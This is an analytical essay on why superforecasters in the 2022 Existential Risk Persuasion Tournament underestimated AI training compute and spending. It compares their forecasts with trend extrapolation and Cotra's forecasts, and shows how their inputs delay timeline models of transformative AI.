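Shared outdated information explains the 2024 error more simply than groupthink does. Forecasters who all start from $10 million and apply similar multipliers will produce similar forecasts even if they never confer. The low starting point accounts for most of the superforecasters' error for 2024. Groupthink might still explain why nobody corrected the figure, but outsiders had no better figure for GPT-4.

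The superforecasters expected spending to grow by less than 6% a year after 2030. General scepticism about AI is a more likely cause than outdated information, which can't explain such slow growth. McCluskey found that many superforecasters regarded recent progress as another round of hype and that he couldn't get them to examine it closely. Yet scepticism about AI risk made little difference to the forecasts. Participants sceptical of the risk forecast $100 million for 2030, and those concerned about it forecast $156 million. Both forecasts were far too low, so whatever held them down also affected people who took powerful AI seriously.

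A shortage of AI specialists probably contributed. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met. He reports that question 45, on the maximum compute used in an AI experiment, drew 33 superforecasters, two domain experts and five other experts. Because that question asked about training compute directly, the answers would be a better guide to what participants expected than the 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP implied by their forecasts of spending and price. On spending, the specialists' high initial median suggests that they had something useful to contribute, but there were so few of them that a few departures or changes of mind could lower the median.

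Participants also had little time for any one question. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. Other participants, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, described hastily written notes and long waits for replies. One often waited more than a week for feedback and had by then forgotten the details of the forecast, so a wrong starting figure could easily go unchallenged. Lack of time doesn't explain why the errors were in the same direction, though, unless rushed participants relied on the same published costs.

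The remaining explanation, that ChatGPT created demand nobody could have predicted, can't account for the whole error. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after forecasting closed, and it surely made investors more willing to pay for large runs. But the rental cost of the largest known run rose from $79 million for GPT-4 to $390 million for GPT-4.5 in about two years, a factor of 2.2 a year. That is slightly slower than the factor of 2.5 a year that Cottier and colleagues measured at rental prices for 2016 to 2023, mostly before ChatGPT. Growth might have slowed without the new demand, but even if it had stopped completely in August 2022, GPT-4's rental cost would still have been more than twice the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024.

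## Other forecasts of the same inputs, and what the errors do to AI timeline models

Extending a published trend would probably have forecast training compute better than either tournament did. If the compute used in the largest known training run had kept doubling every six months from April 2022, it would have reached about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2024. That is within a factor of 2.3 of the actual figure, whether or not unreleased runs are counted. The XPT superforecasters' implied forecast was too low by a factor of 2 to 11.

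The slow spending growth that XPT participants expected also has a large effect on estimates of when very powerful AI will arrive. In two models of AI timelines, replacing the original inputs with XPT forecasts delays the median arrival date by 16 to 40 years.

### Extending the trend in training compute

In April 2022, two months before the XPT began, Google announced PaLM, which it had trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A forecaster could have started from that record and applied a growth rate from Sevilla and colleagues, whose paper had appeared in February. They found that training compute had doubled about every 6 months for machine-learning models in general since 2010, and about every 10 months for the exceptionally large models that companies began to train in late 2015. The end of 2024 was almost 33 months away, so the two rates give:

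(2.5 × 10^24) × 2^(32.9 ÷ 6) ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

(2.5 × 10^24) × 2^(32.9 ÷ 10) ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The ten-month rate gives almost exactly the XPT's implied forecast of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the superforecasters did about as well as someone who had extended the slower trend.

Sevilla and colleagues based that trend on only 16 very large models, and they warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise. They also fitted lines to record-setting models alone, which is the closest match to the forecasters' question about the largest run. Those lines gave doubling times of 7.5 to 8.5 months, or about a year if they included two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. Other estimates published by 2022 varied much more. In the next table, the errors in brackets are in orders of magnitude.

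| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Compute by the end of 2024 (FLOP) | Against Gemini Ultra (largest announced) | Against GPT-4.5 (largest probably completed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | OpenAI's 2018 trend | 2.0 × 10^27 | too high by 41 times (1.61) | too high by 7.8 times (0.89) |
| 6 months | all models since 2010 | 1.1 × 10^26 | too high by 2.2 times (0.35) | too low by 2.3 times (0.37) |
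| 8 months | record-setting models | 4.3 × 10^25 | too low by 1.2 times (0.06) | too low by 6.1 times (0.78) |
| 10 months | very large models | 2.4 × 10^25 | too low by 2.0 times (0.31) | too low by 11 times (1.03) |
| 24 months | largest models, 2018–2020 | 6.5 × 10^24 | too low by 7.7 times (0.89) | too low by 40 times (1.61) |
| no change | PaLM's compute | 2.5 × 10^24 | too low by 20 times (1.30) | too low by 105 times (2.02) |

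The six-month rate is more accurate than the ten-month rate if the largest run used more than about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Gemini Ultra is just below that level, so the two rates are almost equally accurate if only announced runs count. Other evidence favours the faster rate. Epoch AI lists Grok-3, which xAI probably trained mostly in 2024, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and rates the estimate as high-precision. It lists GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That estimate is low-precision and well below the one calculated from the model's chips and training time, but it is still above 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

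The six-month rate was even more accurate for the end of 2025. It gives 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is lower than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 by a factor of only 1.1. The Metaculus medians for that date were too low by factors of 17 and 7.6.

Some of this accuracy is luck. PaLM was already a poor starting point by August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4 with about eight times as much compute. Extending the six-month doubling trend from PaLM gives a record of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for that month, a fifth of what GPT-4 used. But the six-month doubling time was close to the later growth rate. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the compute used in the largest run grew about 12-fold in 25 months, doubling every 6.9 months.

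It is also easy to pick the right trend in hindsight. A forecaster who couldn't choose between the 6-month and 10-month rates might have taken the geometric mean of the two resulting forecasts, 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That almost matches Gemini Ultra's training compute and is five times too low for GPT-4.5's, but both errors are smaller than those of the XPT's implied forecast.

The same method would have improved the spending forecast. At the superforecasters' own price of 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million. This is 4.6 times their median forecast, and GPT-4.5's estimated rental cost is only 2.4 times that amount.

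### How simple rules did across the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares participants' forecasts on the 38 resolved questions with two mechanical rules, one that forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat either rule. Group medians did better, but the evidence that they beat the no-change rule is weak, and there is no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation.

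The median participant forecast better than a sample of educated members of the public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations lower, at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. If an event has a 2% chance of happening in two years, a rule that always forecasts "no" will usually score well, and a forecaster who studies the subject can do only slightly better.

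For training compute, however, the no-change rule would have been at least 20 times too low. Applied to the $10 million that many participants took as the current cost of a large run, it would have been 19 times too low against Gemini Ultra's rental cost and 39 times too low against GPT-4.5's. The tournament-wide result therefore doesn't justify expecting little change in AI inputs. It does support extending trends, but the growth rates published by 2022 lead to forecasts that differ by a factor of more than 300, so forecasters still have to judge which trend to extend.

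### Ajeya Cotra's billion-dollar forecast

In a 2020 report, Cotra forecast that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. No known run had reached that level by the end of 2025. Her forecast was still closer than the superforecasters' on most measures, even though she made it two years earlier.

| Actual cost | Cotra ($1 billion, for 2025) | Superforecasters ($35 million, for 2024) |
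|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, rental or amortised: $490 million | too high by 2.0 times (0.31) | – |
| GPT-4.5, rental: about $390 million | too high by 2.6 times (0.41) | too low by 11 times (1.05) |
| GPT-4.5, amortised: about $265 million | too high by 3.8 times (0.58) | too low by 7.6 times (0.88) |
| Gemini Ultra, rental: $192 million | too high by 5.2 times (0.72) | too low by 5.5 times (0.74) |
| Llama 3.1 405B, amortised: about $50 million | too high by 20 times (1.30) | too low by 1.4 times (0.15) |

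Cotra's forecast is best compared with Grok 4 if "by 2025" includes the whole year, and with the other rows if it means the start of the year. Her forecast was in 2020 dollars, and US prices rose by about 24% from 2020 to 2025, so adjusting for inflation raises the error against Grok 4 to a factor of 2.5 (0.40 orders of magnitude).

Cotra argued that excitement about deep learning would let several companies spend a few hundred million dollars on a training run with only promising research, or very modest value, to show for it. That was a good description of what OpenAI and xAI later did. Grok 4's training cost was only 1.6 times her conservative forecast for 2025, which Hadshar gives as $300 million.

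In August 2022, Cotra wrote that a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed "a little less likely" because technology companies' share prices had fallen. This small revision was in the right direction. XPT participants made their forecasts during the same downturn, and their median for 2024 was almost 30 times lower than her figure for 2025.

### Two models of when transformative AI arrives

Cotra wanted the spending forecast for her model of when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. She defined TAI as software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model, known as biological anchors, has three steps:

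1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train TAI with the methods of 2020. Cotra compared the task with several biological quantities, including the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime and the computation involved in the whole of evolution. The result is a very wide probability distribution.
2. Forecast how much compute a developer could afford each year, from spending and FLOP per dollar, and how far better methods would reduce the amount needed.
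3. For each year, find the probability that the amount needed is no more than the amount a developer could afford.

For example, suppose the distribution gives a 30% chance that TAI needs less than 10^30 FLOP. If, allowing for better methods, a developer could first afford that much in 2045, the model gives a 30% chance that the compute for TAI is affordable by then.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, released in May 2023, has a similar structure to Cotra's, but it estimates the compute that TAI needs by extrapolating scaling laws instead of using biology. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran both models with XPT forecasts of spending and efficiency, and also used XPT forecasts of chip prices in Cotra's. They kept each model's original estimates of the compute TAI needs because the XPT had no forecasts of it.

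| Model and inputs | Median year for TAI | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, Cotra's inputs | 2050 | 46% | – | 78% |
| Biological anchors, superforecasters' inputs | about 2090 | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Direct Approach, Epoch AI's inputs | 2036 | 70% | 76% | 80% |
| Direct Approach, superforecasters' inputs | 2065 | 38% | 53% | 66% |
| Direct Approach, experts' inputs | 2052 | 49% | 65% | 74% |

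Hadshar's posts give differing figures for two of these results. The post on wider timeline results gives a biological anchors median of about 2080 instead of 2090. The post on the Direct Approach gives probabilities of 53% and 65% by 2070 in its table, but 35% and 46% in its list of caveats. The table must be right, because medians of 2065 and 2052 imply probabilities above 50% by 2070.

With the fastest progress in the superforecasters' 90% intervals, the biological anchors median is about 2065, still 15 years later than Cotra's original date, and with the slowest it is after 2100. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040, about 50 years earlier than the date the superforecasters' inputs implied.

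### Why growth in spending causes most of the delay

The Direct Approach shows the effect of spending most clearly. Epoch AI's default inputs start at about $60 million in 2023 and grow by 34–91% a year. The geometric midpoint of that range is 60%. The superforecasters' inputs start at $35 million and grow by 6.4–11% a year, with a midpoint of 8.7%. By 2036, the year of the default median, these paths lead to:

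Epoch AI: $60 million × 1.60^13 ≈ $27 billion

superforecasters: $35 million × 1.087^13 ≈ $103 million

The second figure is about 265 times lower. The starting amounts account for a factor of only 1.7, and 13 years of slower growth account for the remaining factor of about 155. This is why Hadshar found that the estimate of current spending had very little effect on the Direct Approach's results, while yearly growth in spending had the largest effect of any XPT input. Slower improvement in algorithms had nearly as large an effect.

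The experts' spending forecast starts at the same $60 million as Epoch AI's and grows by about 12% a year, reaching roughly $275 million in 2036. That is nearly three times the superforecasters' figure but only about a hundredth of Epoch AI's. This spending path and the experts' slightly faster forecast for efficiency explain why their median date falls between the other two.

In the biological anchors model, the forecasts of growth differ in both directions. The next table extends each rate for 25 years.

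| Input | Cotra, 2025–2050 | Superforecasters, same period | Superforecasters compared with Cotra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on one run | 1,000-fold (doubles every 2.5 years) | 8-fold (8.4 years) | lower by 130 times |
| FLOP per dollar | 1,000-fold (2.5 years) | 68-fold (4.1 years) | lower by 15 times |
| Efficiency of methods | 140- to 5,800-fold (2–3.5 years) | 50,000-fold (1.6 years) | higher by 9 to 360 times |

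Cotra caps spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which would limit the increase in the first row to about 600-fold by 2050. The superforecasters' growth would then be lower by a factor of about 80, still the largest gap that pushes toward later dates. They also started from $35 million instead of $1 billion, which lowers their spending by a further factor of 29.

The efficiency row cancels less of the delay than the simple multiplication suggests. Hadshar reran the model with the superforecasters' halving time lengthened from 1.6 to 2.7 years, to allow for slower progress on general tasks than on image recognition. The results barely changed, presumably because the model limits the total gain from better methods. The superforecasters' efficiency forecast also ran only to 2030, so extending it to 2050 is a much bigger assumption than extending their spending forecast, which did cover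 2050.

### What growth since 2022 implies for the models

Actual spending has grown faster than the inputs to either model. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, which means they double every 6.6 months, compared with every 2.5 years in Cotra's inputs and every 8.4 years in the superforecasters'. Even Epoch AI's default range for the Direct Approach was low. According to Hadshar, the top of that range is a factor of 1.9 a year, although Epoch AI had estimated that training costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.1, between 2009 and 2022.

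Under Epoch AI's default inputs, spending on one run reaches $27 billion in 2036. Other growth rates reach the same amount at very different times:

| Starting point | Growth per year | Reaches $27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025, $490 million | 3.5 times | autumn 2028 |
| Grok 4, July 2025, $490 million | 2.4 times | early 2030 |
| Epoch AI's default, 2023, $60 million | 1.6 times | 2036 |
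| XPT experts, 2023, $60 million | 1.12 times | about 2075 |
| XPT superforecasters, 2023, $35 million | 1.087 times | about 2103 |

On either measured trend, developers would therefore reach the default model's 2036 level of spending six to eight years early. TAI would not necessarily arrive that much earlier, because the model's date also depends on efficiency, chip prices and the amount of compute TAI needs. But the spending input responsible for much of the XPT's delay has so far been much too low.

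It is less clear how much this should change a forecast for 2050, because fast growth has to end. If spending grew 3.5 times a year from Grok 4's cost, it would reach Cotra's limit of about $300 billion around the end of the summer of 2030. At 2.4 times a year, it would reach the limit in late 2032. If spending then grew only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, it would be about $600 billion in 2050. It would have doubled every 2.4 years on average from 2025 to 2050, almost the same as Cotra's 2.5. So if the recent trend continued, high spending would arrive more than a decade earlier than Cotra forecast, but her 2050 figure would not be much too low.

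Grok 4, however, has already exceeded the superforecasters' 2050 median of about $300 million. If no developer ever spent more than Grok 4's $490 million on a run, that median would still be too low by a factor of 1.6, but spending in 2050 would be about 1,200 times below Cotra's limit. The models' results therefore depend much more on whether growth continues than on correcting the 2024 forecast.

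The cost of the largest run may also become a less useful measure of what developers invest in AI. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although its projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had shifted its effort towards post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Epoch AI also estimated that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models took only about $500 million, or 10%, of its 2024 spending on research computing. Someone who updated either timeline model with only the cost of the largest run could mistake a change in how companies use their computing for a slowdown in investment.

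### What the superforecasters themselves believed

The dates of 2065 and 2090 are model outputs, not the superforecasters' own forecasts. Hadshar thought XPT participants were unlikely to accept either model's assumptions. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% probability of TAI by 2070, compared with 35% from biological anchors and 53% from the Direct Approach with superforecasters' inputs. The median expert gave 16%, compared with 65% from the Direct Approach with experts' inputs.

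The survey defined TAI by economic growth, as AI that raises annual world output more than 15% above its previous peak. Cotra's model is about whether someone could afford the necessary compute. She expected it to overstate the chance of TAI in the very near term, because data, testing or regulation could still hold developers back, and to understate it in the long run, because researchers might find another route. A participant could accept the model's compute forecasts and still doubt that TAI would follow, or that AI would raise growth so much.

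Replacing Epoch AI's inputs to the Direct Approach with the superforecasters' lowers the probability of TAI by 2070 from 76% to 53%. The superforecasters' survey answer is another 49 percentage points lower. By this rough calculation, the inputs account for about a third of the difference between the default model and what superforecasters said they believed, and less than a fifth for the experts. Persuading participants that spending would grow quickly might therefore have changed their timelines much less than the models imply.

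The survey answers are not very reliable. The organisers collected them between November 2022 and February 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Participants did not discuss their answers with each other and were not rewarded for accuracy. The superforecasters' median probability for growth above 15% by 2100 was 3%, lower than their 3.75% for the same event by 2070, although the longer period includes the shorter one. About 26% of them gave artificial general intelligence at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years. Their forecasts during the tournament pointed to earlier dates, with a median of 2060 for when a single system would pass a set of four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human.

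The models' dates also depend heavily on the estimate of how much compute TAI needs, which no XPT question covered. With a low enough estimate, TAI could arrive very soon even with the slow growth in spending that the superforecasters predicted, but if the estimate is high, developers would still be short of compute after several more years of growth at 3.5 times a year.
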